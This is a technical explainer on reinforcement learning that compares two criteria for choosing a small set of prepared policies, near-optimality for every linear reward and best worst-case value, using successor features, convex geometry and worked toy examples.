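# Choosing a small set of policies: near-optimal for every reward, or best for the worst-case reward

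## Preparing policies before the reward is known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Usually a designer first defines the reward, and the agent then learns one way of behaving that earns a lot of it. Sometimes the reward is not known until later. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods keep changing. Similarly, a company that runs a language model may serve users who disagree about how cautious or brief it should be.

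In cases like these, the agent or its developer can prepare several policies in advance and pick one when the reward is known. There may be infinitely many possible rewards but room for only a few policies, so they need a rule for choosing which policies to keep. One rule is to keep enough policies that, whatever the reward, at least one is near-optimal. Another is to keep the policies that give the best result under the worst-case reward. A toy problem is enough to introduce the concepts needed to state either rule exactly.

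### A corridor with coffee and food

*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) uses a 10 × 10 grid with two kinds of item, coffee and food, either of which the agent may want or want to avoid. We can simplify this to four cells in a row, with coffee in the first, the agent starting in the second, nothing in the third and food in the fourth. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays put. It picks up any item in a cell it enters, and items don't come back.

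This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field. An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each step, and *dynamics*, which give the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant. Here, that is the agent's position and which items remain, which makes twelve states. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each action in every state if the policy is randomised.

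Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full, one on the second is multiplied by 0.9, and one on the fourth by 0.9³ = 0.729. The *value* of a policy is its expected total discounted reward from the start. If each item is worth 1, fetching the coffee and then the food has value 1 + 0.729 = 1.729, while the opposite order gives 0.9 + 0.656 = 1.556. If the coffee is worth −1 instead, the agent should take the food and stop, even though the corridor is the same.

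### The order of events

Everything that follows assumes this sequence:

1. The agent knows the dynamics, or learns them.
2. It prepares a set of policies, knowing only the class of rewards that might come.
3. It finds out the reward.
4. It picks one policy from the set and runs it.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls steps 2 to 4 the "unknown weights scenario". The reward's weights become known only after planning, but before execution, so the planner must return a set of policies. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) divides the same sequence into a learning or planning phase, a selection phase and an execution phase.

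The reward in step 3 need not be a formula. In the survey's "decision support" scenario, a person looks through the set and picks a policy without writing down a trade-off. This can be the more realistic case. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who rates helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and gets a language model that behaves differently from what they had in mind. A small set of trained models would let that user compare behaviour directly.

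In step 1, an agent can learn the dynamics without seeing any reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an algorithm that first explores with no reward signal and then, with no further interaction, computes near-optimal policies for any number of rewards supplied afterwards. For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a tolerance ε, the exploration takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, times a polynomial in H and logarithmic factors. The paper proves a lower bound of order S²AH²/ε², so no algorithm can do much better.

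An agent that has learned the dynamics this well could skip step 2, wait for the reward and plan from scratch. In a corridor with twelve states, it probably should. But planning takes time, and a good model of a complex environment is hard to build. With language models, producing a policy for a new reward can mean another fine-tuning run. Preparing policies in advance also lets people inspect them before the reward arrives.

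### Why the set has to be small

The cost of training depends on how many policies the developer optimises, including any it later discards. The costs of storage, serving, maintenance and checking depend on how many it keeps. Kim and colleagues point out that evaluating even one candidate model through human review or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) can be expensive. They therefore try to reduce both the number of optimisation runs and the size of the final set, which they call a portfolio.

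The person choosing can also consider only so many policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) considers a health programme with a limited budget, whose staff must decide which participants to contact. Its method gives the staff three policies, few enough to discuss in a meeting, with charts of how each one affects people of different ages and levels of education.

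In smaller systems, the constraint may be memory. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues suggest storing a new policy's statistics only when its task differs enough from the tasks already covered, or overwriting the nearest old entry when memory is full.

### Features, weights and return vectors

To say anything about all possible rewards at once, the rewards need a common structure. The usual choice is to build them from *features*, measured quantities of each step. The corridor has two: φ₁ is 1 on a step that picks up the coffee and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ does the same for the food. A reward is *linear* in the features if it is a weighted sum of them:

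r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ = w·φ

The *weight vector* w = (w₁, w₂) sets how much each feature counts, with negative weights for unwanted items. Once the features are fixed, choosing a reward means choosing w.

Each policy gets a vector as well. Its *return vector* ψ is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy from the start state; the literature calls it the policy's successor features. In the corridor, "coffee, then food" has ψ = (1, 0.729). The value of a policy is then a dot product, because w is the same at every step and comes out of the sum:

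value = E[Σ γᵗ w·φₜ] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φₜ] = w·ψ

The dynamics and the policy affect only ψ, and the reward affects only w. An agent that has stored ψ can therefore score the policy on a new reward with one multiplication per feature and no new experience. Barreto, Hou and colleagues illustrate this with a commute of length 4 that passes a café with three-star coffee and five-star food. If the agent gives distance a weight of −1.5, coffee 1 and food 0, the route scores −6 + 3 = −3. If the agent is hungry and raises the weight on food to 1, the route scores −6 + 3 + 5 = 2.

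Here are five policies for the corridor, with their values under three weight vectors (coffee's weight first):

| Policy | ψ | w = (1, 1) | w = (1, 3) | w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then food | (1, 0.729) | 1.729 | 3.187 | 0.271 |
| Food, then coffee | (0.656, 0.9) | 1.556 | 3.356 | −0.244 |
| Coffee only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food only | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

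Fetching the food first is better only when food is worth at least slightly more than twice as much as coffee. The "food only" policy is best for w = (−1, 1), and the "neither" policy is best when both items are unwanted.

In larger problems the agent has to estimate ψ. It can use ordinary reinforcement learning methods, because ψ obeys the same kind of recursion as value. ψ equals the features of the current step plus γ times the return vector from the next state. An error in ψ changes a score by at most the length of w times the length of the error. If the agent sees individual rewards but never the formula behind them, it may also need to estimate the weights, which is a standard regression problem.

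Results from different papers can be hard to compare because returns are not always scaled the same way. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) multiplies every return vector by 1 − γ, which keeps its entries between 0 and 1 when the features are in that range. The corridor figures omit this factor. It doesn't affect which policy is best, but with γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.01 on the paper's scale is a shortfall of 1 on the scale of the corridor figures.

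### The achievable region

The five return vectors, plotted as points in a plane, are the corners of a pentagon. The return vector of every other policy for the corridor lies inside the pentagon or on its edge. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows "coffee only" or "food only" has the return vector (0.5, 0.45), halfway between the vectors of those two policies. If an agent delays before picking anything up, its return vector shrinks towards (0, 0).

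This pentagon is the corridor's *achievable region*, the set of all return vectors that some policy attains. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) explains that this region is always convex because randomising between policies averages their return vectors, so every point on the line segment between two achievable points is also achievable. Over a finite number of steps there are finitely many deterministic policies, and the region is the convex hull of their return vectors. The paper shows the region for a 3 × 3 grid with two features. At one of the states it also has five corners, each belonging to a policy that is optimal from that state under a different reward.

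The optimal value for w is then the largest w·ψ over the region:

v\*(w) = max w·ψ, over all ψ in the achievable region

A linear function on a polygon (or its equivalent in more dimensions) always reaches its maximum at one or more corners. So an agent that stored a policy for each corner would have an optimal policy ready for every linear reward, but there can be far too many corners to store.

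### How much linearity leaves out

Weighted sums of coffee and food cannot express every reward. For example, no choice of w₁ and w₂ rewards the agent for standing still in the third cell. In a finite problem, we can remove this limitation by giving each state-action pair (s, a) its own indicator feature, which equals 1 when the agent takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. Exactly one feature equals 1 at each step, so if its weight is r(s, a), then w·φ = r(s, a). Any reward function of state and action is therefore linear in these features. If the reward also depends on the next state, we can use its average over next states as r(s, a) without changing any policy's value. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues get the same result by giving every transition its own indicator.

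The drawback is the number of weights. The corridor has twelve states and three actions, so it goes from two features to 36, one for each state-action pair, and ψ becomes a discounted count of how often the agent uses each pair. The increase is far greater in larger problems. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) uses a 10 × 10 item grid with two item types and around 10¹⁵ states. With four actions per state, the number of weights would rise from two to about 4 × 10¹⁵.

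Indicator features cover rewards that the agent collects step by step, but not every objective applied to the totals at the end. In the health programme, for example, staff might choose a welfare function that scores a policy by the outcome of the worst-off group. That score is the minimum of several totals, which is not a weighted sum of them.

### Scoring a set of policies

Suppose the agent has stored n policies with return vectors ψ₁, …, ψₙ, and now learns w. The simplest thing it can do is score each of them and run the winner. The value it gets is the *set-max value*:

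V(w) = max(w·ψ₁, …, w·ψₙ)

*Regret* is what it loses by not having the optimal policy:

regret(w) = v\*(w) − V(w)

Suppose the set contains only "coffee, then food" and "neither". When both items are worth 1, the set-max value is 1.729 and the regret is zero. With weights (1, 3), the set-max value rises to 3.187, but the regret is 0.169 because fetching the food first would have been better. With weights (1, −1), the best policy in the set is still "coffee, then food", with a value of 0.271. "Coffee only" would have earned 1, so the regret is 0.729.

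The agent can also mix stored policies along the way, a method called *generalised policy improvement* (GPI). For this it needs ψᵢ(s, a), the discounted feature totals from taking action a in state s and following policy i from then on. In every state it reaches, it takes the action with the highest score under any of the stored policies:

action in s = the a that maximises max over i of w·ψᵢ(s, a)

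If the set is "coffee only" and "food only", and both items are worth 1, the set-max value is 1, from fetching the coffee and stopping. Under GPI, the agent evaluates each first move separately. Moving left picks up the coffee, and then following "food only" picks up the food on the fourth move, for a total of 1.729. No other first move scores above 0.9, so the agent goes left. In the coffee cell it repeats the comparison, finds that heading right scores best, and ends up with both items, although neither stored policy collects both. GPI never does worse than set-max when the stored values are exact.

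### The two criteria as formulas

Both criteria also need a class of rewards W, the set of weight vectors that might occur. Zahavy and colleagues use the ball of all weight vectors of length at most 1, so any feature may turn out to be unwanted. Kim and colleagues (2026) use non-negative weights that sum to 1, so having more of an objective is never worse. Without some limit on the size of the weights, a fixed tolerance would mean nothing, because multiplying w by ten multiplies every value and every regret by ten without changing the best policy.

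A set is *ε-optimal* if its regret is at most ε for every w in W. The first criterion picks the smallest such set:

minimise n, subject to v\*(w) − max(w·ψ₁, …, w·ψₙ) ≤ ε for every w in W

This is the plain additive version. Kim and colleagues allow a percentage shortfall as well as a fixed one. They also subtract from each policy's value a penalty for deviating from a reference model. The penalty doesn't depend on w, so rescoring a stored policy is just as easy.

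The second criterion, from Zahavy and colleagues, fixes n in advance. The *worst-case value* of a set is its lowest set-max value over W, and the criterion picks the n policies that make it as high as possible:

maximise, over sets of n policies, the minimum over w in W of max(w·ψ₁, …, w·ψₙ)

The order of the operations matches the order of events. The agent commits to a set, the most adverse reward for that set arrives, and the agent then responds with the best policy it has. The optimal value v\*(w) appears in the first formula and is absent from the second. (Putting it back while keeping n fixed gives a further criterion, minimax regret.)

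## How the two criteria differ

For linear rewards, each criterion measures a distance to the convex hull of the chosen return vectors. The worst-case value depends on the hull's distance from the origin. The largest regret, which includes the optimal value v\*(w), depends on the hull's distance from the farthest point of the achievable region.

Unless a source is named, the derivations and numbers below are new, and they use only standard facts about convex sets. Let W be the unit ball (all weight vectors of length at most 1), as Zahavy and colleagues do. Let K be the achievable region, and let C be the convex hull of the chosen return vectors ψ₁, …, ψₙ. C is a point for one policy, a line segment for two, and usually a triangle for three. C lies inside K because K is convex.

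Since a linear function peaks at a corner, we can write the set-max value as a maximum over the whole hull:

V(w) = max(w·ψ₁, …, w·ψₙ) = max w·c, over all c in C

### The worst-case value as a distance

Let c\* be the point of C closest to the origin, and |c\*| its length. Since c\* belongs to C, the set-max value V(w) is at least w·c\* for every reward w in the ball. A dot product is never lower than minus the product of the two lengths, and the length of w is at most 1, so V(w) ≥ −|c\*|.

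One reward does push it that low. Let w have length 1 and point from c\* straight towards the origin, so that w = −c\*/|c\*|. Every point c in C satisfies c\*·c ≥ |c\*|². Otherwise a small step from c\* towards c would bring us nearer to the origin, and c\* is already the nearest point. Dividing by −|c\*| gives w·c ≤ −|c\*| for every c in C, and therefore V(w) ≤ −|c\*|. (If the origin is itself in C, w = 0 gives a value of 0.) So:

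worst-case value = −(distance from the origin to C)

For a single policy this is −|ψ|, which is also the starting value in Zahavy and colleagues' algorithm.

Suppose the agent in the corridor stores the policies "coffee only" and "food only". C is then the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 0.9), and its distance from the origin is 0.669, so the worst-case value is −0.669. This value occurs at the reward w = (−0.669, −0.743), which penalizes both items, while each stored policy picks one up.

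### The largest regret as a distance

Now take any point k in K and ask by how much some reward can favour it over the stored policies. For a given w, the advantage of k is w·k − V(w), which equals −max w·(c − k) over all c in C. Subtracting k from every point of C moves k to the origin, so the distance formula for the worst-case value applies to the shifted hull. The largest advantage of k over all rewards is then the distance from k to C. Regret is the advantage of the best k for each w, so:

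largest regret = greatest distance from any point of K to C

Distance to a convex set is a convex function, so its maximum over K is at a corner. A set of policies is therefore ε-optimal exactly when every corner of K is within ε of C. In the corridor, K has only five corners. In *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, Yang (2026) proves the same identity for box-shaped weights, with a distance that adds up the coordinate differences.

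The distance is measured to the hull, which can be much closer than the nearest stored policy. In one of Yang's examples, an agent keeps options with feature totals (0, 0) and (2, 4) and gives up (1, 3). By his measure, the two it keeps are 4 and 2 away from (1, 3), but their mixture (1.5, 3) is only 0.5 away. The agent therefore never loses more than 0.5 by giving up (1, 3). It doesn't have to run the mixture to get this benefit, because whenever (1, 3) is much better than one of the remaining options, the other is nearly as good.

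Back in the corridor, the corner farthest from the hull of "coffee only" and "food only" is "neither", at a distance of 0.669. We can compare this pair with another of the same size:

| Stored policies | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee only" and "food only" | −0.669 | 0.669 |
| "Neither" and "coffee, then food" | 0 | 0.727 |

The two criteria rank these pairs in opposite orders. Storing "neither" puts the origin in C, which raises the worst-case value to 0. This is the highest value any set can reach, because every policy earns 0 under the reward w = 0. However, without "food only", an agent that wants the food and not the coffee can lose up to 0.727.

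The agent could even discard "coffee, then food" and keep a worst-case value of 0 with "neither" alone. So in this corridor, never picking anything up is optimal under the worst-case criterion, however many policies the agent can keep. That policy's largest regret is 1.238.

### Near-optimal for every reward implies near-best for the worst

An ε-optimal set always does well on the worst-case criterion. Let m be the lowest value that v\*(w) takes over W.

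1. No set has a worst-case value above m. At the reward where v\*(w) = m, no policy earns more than m, whether or not the agent has stored it.
2. A set containing every policy has a worst-case value of exactly m, because its set-max value is v\*(w) for every reward. So m is the best worst-case value that any set can have. Zahavy and colleagues use this equality in one of their proofs.
3. If a set is ε-optimal, then V(w) ≥ v\*(w) − ε ≥ m − ε for every w. Its worst-case value is therefore at least m − ε.

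The argument doesn't use linearity, so it holds for any class of rewards with a lowest optimal value. It also compares the ε-optimal set with sets of every size, including much larger ones.

In the distance picture, the same result follows from the triangle inequality. If C comes within ε of every point of K, it comes within ε of the point of K closest to the origin, so C is at most ε farther from the origin than K is.

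ε-optimality keeps the regret small at every reward, but to bound the worst-case value, the proof only needs it to be small at the reward where V(w) is lowest. The regret at all other rewards could be very large.

This is why the implication doesn't run the other way. Suppose a set has the best possible worst-case value, m. Then V(w) ≥ m for every w, and all that follows about regret is:

regret(w) ≤ v\*(w) − m

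The worst-case guarantee is strong for a reward under which even the optimal policy does badly, but weak for a reward under which some policy would do very well. Having the right policy arguably matters most in the second case.

### A choice among four outcomes

A single decision shows how large the gap can be. An agent picks one of four outcomes, and each outcome has its own feature, which is 1 if the agent picks that outcome and 0 otherwise. A *pure* policy always picks the same outcome, so the four pure policies have return vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. K is the set of all probability distributions over the outcomes, a tetrahedron with the pure policies at its corners.

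| Stored policies | Point of C nearest the origin | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random policy | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Three pure policies | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) | −0.577 | 1.155 |
| All four pure policies | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | −0.5 | 0 |

The uniformly random policy has a return vector of length ½, so its worst-case value is −0.5. This worst case occurs under the reward w = (−½, −½, −½, −½). Every one of the four outcomes yields −½ under this reward, so the random policy is optimal and has no regret.

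The random policy's regret is largest for other rewards, such as w = (0.866, −0.289, −0.289, −0.289). Always picking the first outcome would earn 0.866 under this reward, while the random policy averages 0, so its regret is 0.866. This equals the distance from (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) to any corner, √(9/16 + 3/16).

With three pure policies, C is the face of the tetrahedron opposite the missing corner. The point (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) is the closest point on this face to the origin, at a distance of 0.577, and also to the missing corner, at a distance of √(1 + ⅓) = 1.155. The worst-case reward is −0.577 for each of the three stored outcomes and 0 for the missing one.

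With all four pure policies, C equals K and the regret is zero for every reward. But the worst-case value is still −0.5, which is the best possible for features of this kind, by Zahavy and colleagues' bound of −1/√d.

The random policy and the full set of four pure policies have the same worst-case value, so a developer who looked only at that value would see no reason to store four policies instead of one. But an agent with all four pure policies always gets the best outcome, while an agent with the random policy picks at random no matter what it learns about the reward.

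In the middle row, three pure policies do worse than the random policy on both measures, but most people would probably prefer them. If w has length 1 and every direction is equally likely, the expected set-max value is 0 for the random policy, 0.45 for three pure policies and 0.55 for all four. Both criteria depend only on an extreme case, so they can miss partial progress. If the agent has the random policy and adds three of the pure ones, the worst-case value stays at −0.5 and the largest regret stays at 0.866. The largest regret drops to zero only when the agent adds the fourth.

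### The same gap in trained agents

In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) found a similar gap in experiments. They compared Zahavy and colleagues' worst-case algorithm with their own method, which looks for a set containing an optimal policy for every non-negative weighting of the features. They call an ε-optimal set an ε-convex coverage set. The worst-case algorithm repeatedly adds an optimal policy for the reward on which the current set does worst, and stops when the worst-case value no longer improves.

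One test was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine searches a 10 × 11 grid. The two features are the value of the treasure it collects and a time penalty of −1 per step. Alegre and colleagues scored each method on 64 randomly drawn weightings of these features, over 30 random seeds. The worst-case algorithm learned no new policies after solving the task with the lowest optimal value, and ended with a suboptimal set.

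The inequality for regret explains why. The optimal value is lowest when all the weight is on time, so that only a quick finish matters. A policy that finishes as quickly as possible also has its lowest value at that weighting, because moving weight from the time penalty to the treasure can only raise its score. This policy alone therefore has the best worst-case value any set can have. Adding policies that travel farther for more valuable treasure would reduce regret under other weightings but can't improve the worst-case value.

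In a larger environment with four rooms and three types of object, the worst-case algorithm had the best set for the first five iterations, then stopped at a suboptimal set. So optimizing for the worst case can be a good way to start. The scores are averages over test weightings, so we can tell from them that some regret remained, but not how large it was in the worst case. Alegre and colleagues also point out that the worst-case method has no guarantee over the whole space of linear rewards.

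### Why adapting to the reward earns no credit

The tie between the random policy and the four pure policies has a more general explanation. In the worst-case formula, the reward arrives first and the agent then picks a policy. Suppose we reverse the order and make the agent commit to one point c of C before it learns the reward. Committing early can't help, so:

max over c in C of (min over w in W of w·c) ≤ min over w in W of (max over c in C of w·c)

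By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal if C and W are convex, closed and bounded, since w·c is linear in w and in c. The unit ball and the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 both meet these conditions.

The right-hand side is the worst-case value of the set. On the left, committing to c = λ₁ψ₁ + … + λₙψₙ means drawing policy i with probability λᵢ at the start and following it to the end, without seeing the reward. So there is always a random mixture of the stored policies with the same worst-case value as an agent that sees the reward before picking the best stored policy. For the unit ball, this mixture has return vector c\*.

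Suppose the weights in the "coffee only" and "food only" example are now non-negative and sum to 1. An agent that follows "coffee only" with probability 0.474 and "food only" otherwise has an expected discounted total of 0.474 for each item, so it earns 0.474 whatever the weights are. An agent that sees the weights before choosing earns 1 when only coffee matters and 0.9 when only food matters. Its lowest value is 0.474, at w = (0.474, 0.526). Seeing the weights therefore raises an agent's value by up to 0.526 but does not raise its worst-case value.

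Zahavy and colleagues treat finding the single policy, possibly randomised, with the shortest return vector as a related but separate problem. They correctly note that the two procedures lead to different policies, and that a mixture can do worse than the best policy in it. But the minimax theorem implies that the best worst-case value is the same for both problems. The single policy's return vector is the point of K closest to the origin, so no set of policies of any size has a better worst-case value. If randomised policies are allowed and W is the unit ball, storing more than one policy never improves the best worst-case value.

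Researchers in robust optimisation know this equivalence from planning problems with uncertain costs. *Approximation Guarantees for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (Kurtz, 2021) describes a planner who prepares k complete solutions, such as evacuation plans for a building, and uses the one with the lowest cost once the costs are known. If the possible cost vectors form a convex set, the planner's worst-case cost equals that of the best weighted average of at most k solutions.

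Kurtz also explains why extra solutions eventually stop helping. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in an n-dimensional convex hull is a weighted average of at most n + 1 of the points that span it. The best average lies on the boundary, where n points suffice, so preparing more than n solutions doesn't lower the worst-case cost.

The same reasoning applies to policies. A set of d deterministic policies is enough for the best possible worst-case value when there are d non-negative features and the weights range over the unit ball. Zero regret can take far more policies because it requires one at every corner of K. In the corridor, there are two features and K has five corners, so two policies are enough for the best worst-case value, but zero regret takes five.

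The minimax argument, which would make the two orders give the same value, does not apply to regret. It requires the objective to be concave in w, the variable we maximise over. The regret of a fixed mixture is v\*(w) − w·c, and v\*(w) is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. Waiting for the reward can therefore reduce the largest regret. In the four-outcome problem, the best blind mixture has a largest regret of 0.866, whereas an agent that waits and then picks among the four pure policies has none.

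### When adapting does raise the worst-case value

The minimax argument requires W to be convex. A finite list of tasks isn't convex, so the argument doesn't apply, and the worst-case criterion can favour sets of policies that let the agent adapt.

Suppose that exactly one of the four outcomes is worth 1, the others are worth nothing, and the agent learns which one is worth 1 before choosing. W then contains only (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). With all four pure policies stored, the agent earns 1 in every case. A policy that chooses at random without using the reward gives some outcome a probability of at most ¼, so its worst-case value is at most ¼. Here the worst-case criterion ranks the full set above the random policy.

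If we add every weighted average of the four tasks to the list, the advantage disappears. Every choice has value ¼ on the average task (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so the worst-case value of the full set falls from 1 to ¼.

Goerigk, Kurtz and Poss (2019), in *Min-Max-Min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Discrete Budgeted Uncertainty*, point out the same effect in their setting, where at most a fixed number of costs rise above their expected level. With several solutions, the worst case can fall between the listed scenarios, so replacing the list by its convex hull can change the result. It makes no difference with a single solution, because the cost of one solution is linear in the scenario and its worst case is therefore always on the list.

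For example, suppose a driver has two routes that share no roads, and at most one road can be closed. At least one route is always open. But the convex hull also contains a scenario in which both routes are half closed, where having two routes doesn't help. Goerigk and colleagues write that modelling failures of this kind requires the discrete version. Similarly, a developer who knows the full list of tasks an agent might face should probably leave averages of those tasks out of W unless they could occur.

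The equality can also fail if W is the unit sphere, which contains only weight vectors of length 1 and so leaves out the interior of the ball, including the reward w = 0. This doesn't change the worst-case value if the features are non-negative and the return vectors aren't zero, because Zahavy and colleagues prove that the worst-case weights in the ball then have length 1. If the features can take both signs, C may surround the origin, and then the worst-case values for the sphere and the ball differ.

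Suppose an agent takes one step north, south, east or west, and the two features are its displacements east and north. The four return vectors are (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and C is a diamond centred on the origin. Over the ball, the worst-case reward is w = 0 and the worst-case value is 0. An agent that picks a direction at random has the same worst-case value.

If the reward can be any vector on the sphere, the worst case for the set is a diagonal one such as w = (0.707, 0.707), where the agent still earns 0.707 by going north or east. A blind mixture can't guarantee more than 0, because some reward is always opposite or perpendicular to the mixture's return vector.

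When C surrounds the origin, its worst-case value over the sphere is the distance from the origin to the nearest point on the boundary of C, so policies that spread out in all directions raise this value. The largest regret is the same over the sphere as over the ball, because scaling w up to length 1 increases the regret in proportion.

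## Choosing policies for the worst-case reward

In most problems, we can't find the set of n policies with the highest worst-case value by trying every set, because a problem with S states and A actions has A^S deterministic policies to combine. Zahavy and colleagues therefore build the set one policy at a time, and they prove that every addition raises the worst-case value. We can also show, though they don't claim it, that their method ends at the highest worst-case value any set can have.

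### The loop

The method draws a random weight vector, trains a policy for it, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find the worst-case reward for the current set, meaning the w in the unit ball at which the set-max value is lowest.
2. Train a policy to maximise that reward, and estimate its return vector.
3. If the new policy earns more under this reward than every policy in the set, add it and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

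Step 1 is a small optimisation problem:

minimise t, subject to w·ψᵢ ≤ t for every stored policy i, and |w| ≤ 1

The problem is convex, so standard software can find its global minimum. Solving it requires only the stored return vectors and no new experience. Step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward, and it takes nearly all of the computation.

### Three rounds with four routes

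Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a site by one of four routes. The two features are the minutes it spends indoors and outdoors, and its owner might like or dislike either. Without discounting, the return vectors are (10, 0) for the "indoor" route, (0, 10) for "outdoor", (6, 2) for "shortcut" and (9, 12) for "detour". Unlike the agent in the coffee-and-food corridor, the robot can't keep both totals at zero.

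Say the random first reward is (0.707, −0.707), which favours time indoors. The best policy for it is "indoor", and the loop continues as follows:

| Routes in the set | Point of C nearest the origin | Worst-case value | Worst-case reward | Best route for that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | (10, 0) | −10 | (−1, 0) | Outdoor, with value 0 |
| Indoor, outdoor | (5, 5) | −7.07 | (−0.707, −0.707) | Shortcut, with value −5.66 |
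| Indoor, outdoor, shortcut | (4.8, 3.6) | −6 | (−0.8, −0.6) | Outdoor or shortcut, with value −6 |

With only "indoor" in the set, the worst-case reward penalises time indoors and ignores time outdoors. Training on it produces "outdoor". The robot can now avoid time indoors or time outdoors but not both, so the worst-case reward penalises both equally, and training on that produces "shortcut". In the third round, no route earns more than the −6 the set already earns, so the loop stops without adding "detour".

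### Why every round raises the worst-case value

The worst-case value is minus the distance from the origin to the hull C, so raising it means bringing C closer to the origin. The worst-case reward points from the nearest point c\* towards the origin. If a new policy with return vector ψ earns more than −|c\*| under that reward, then c\*·ψ < |c\*|². As in the derivation of the distance formula, a small step from c\* towards ψ then reaches a point closer to the origin, and the new hull contains that point.

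Zahavy and colleagues prove this "strict improvement" differently, by first showing that each set has only one worst-case reward. If adding a policy left the worst-case value unchanged, the worst-case reward would also stay the same. But the new policy earns more than the old set under that reward, which is a contradiction. They assume non-negative features with return vectors that aren't all zero, while the geometric proof only requires that the origin lie outside C.

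They also prove that once the loop stops, adding any single policy would not raise the worst-case value. Adding two at once, or starting from a different policy, might still raise it. They write that in general they can't say anything about the algorithm's final value.

The loop adds policies greedily but still ends at the global optimum. It stops when no policy earns more than the current set does under that set's worst-case reward. No other set of policies, however large, can then earn more under that reward, so no other set has a higher worst-case value.

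By the same reasoning, no set can have a worst-case value higher than the optimal value under the worst-case reward found in any round. With "indoor" and "outdoor" stored, that limit is −5.66 and the set's worst-case value is −7.07, so it can rise by at most 1.41 (it actually rises by 1.07). A developer could stop as soon as the largest possible gain is too small to justify another training run.

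Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, but the ceiling also limits the resulting loss. If the last policy falls short of optimal by at most δ, the final worst-case value is within δ of the best possible.

These guarantees make the method attractive when nobody knows how likely each reward is, since it doesn't need a probability distribution over rewards. It also works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that can solve the individual tasks.

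### A search for the nearest point

When the loop stops, c\*·ψ ≥ |c\*|² for every achievable ψ. This is exactly the condition for c\* to be the point of the achievable region K closest to the origin. So the loop finds that point, even though the agent can explore K only by training policies.

*The minimum Euclidean-norm point in a convex polytope* (De Loera, Haddock and Rademacher, 2017) analyses a method for this problem that Philip Wolfe published in 1974. The method keeps a few corners of the polytope at a time and finds the point in their convex hull closest to the origin. If another corner violates the inequality above, the method adds it, discards any corners it no longer needs, and repeats.

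The new corner can be the one with the lowest dot product with x, the current nearest point. The method then needs only a procedure that returns this corner for any x, rather than a list of all the corners. *Provable Submodular Minimization using Wolfe's Algorithm* (2014) calls this procedure a linear optimisation oracle. In the loop, a training run is the oracle, because minimising x·ψ is the same as maximising the reward with weights −x.

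If training is exact and each run returns a deterministic policy, the loop must end, because K then has finitely many corners and every round adds one that isn't already in the set. The number of rounds is less certain. De Loera and colleagues built examples on which Wolfe's method takes exponentially many steps, but they used a different rule, which adds the improving corner closest to the origin. They expect the dot-product rule to take only polynomial time on those examples.

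### Which policies the agent can discard

Zahavy and colleagues call a policy *active* if it earns the worst-case value under the worst-case reward. They prove that discarding all the inactive policies leaves the worst-case value unchanged. In the final set of routes, "outdoor" and "shortcut" are active because both earn −6 under the worst-case reward. "Indoor" earns −8, so it is inactive. The robot can discard "indoor" because the nearest point, (4.8, 3.6), is a mixture of 20% "outdoor" and 80% "shortcut" and stays in the hull without it.

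By the earlier argument from Carathéodory's theorem, the agent never has to store more than d of the active policies, where d is the number of features, though it may have to train more than d policies to find them.

If the agent discards a policy while the loop is still running, it may need that policy again. De Loera and colleagues give an example with four points in three dimensions where Wolfe's method adds one of the points, drops it and then has to add it back. In the loop, this would mean training the same policy twice.

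The other drawback appears when the reward isn't the worst one. If the owner likes time indoors and doesn't care about time outdoors, a robot that kept "indoor" earns 10, while one that kept only the active routes earns 6.

### The limit for indicator features

Suppose the features are indicators, one for each state or cluster of states, so that exactly one equals 1 at each step. If returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, each entry of a policy's return vector is the share of discounted time the policy spends in the corresponding state or cluster. Every return vector therefore lies in the simplex, the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1.

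In this case Zahavy and colleagues prove that no set of policies has a worst-case value above −1/√d. This is because, as in the four-outcome problem, every policy earns exactly −1/√d when every feature has a weight of −1/√d.

A set reaches this limit if some mixture of its policies spends an equal share of time on each feature. For example, it could contain d policies that each stay on a different feature. The limit rises with the number of features, from −0.447 for five to −0.316 for ten, because a weight vector of length 1 can't penalise many features heavily at once.

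Generalised policy improvement can't exceed the limit either, since every policy earns the same under this reward. More generally, if training is exact, the stored policies are optimal under the final worst-case reward when the loop ends, so combining them can raise the value under other rewards but not the worst-case value.

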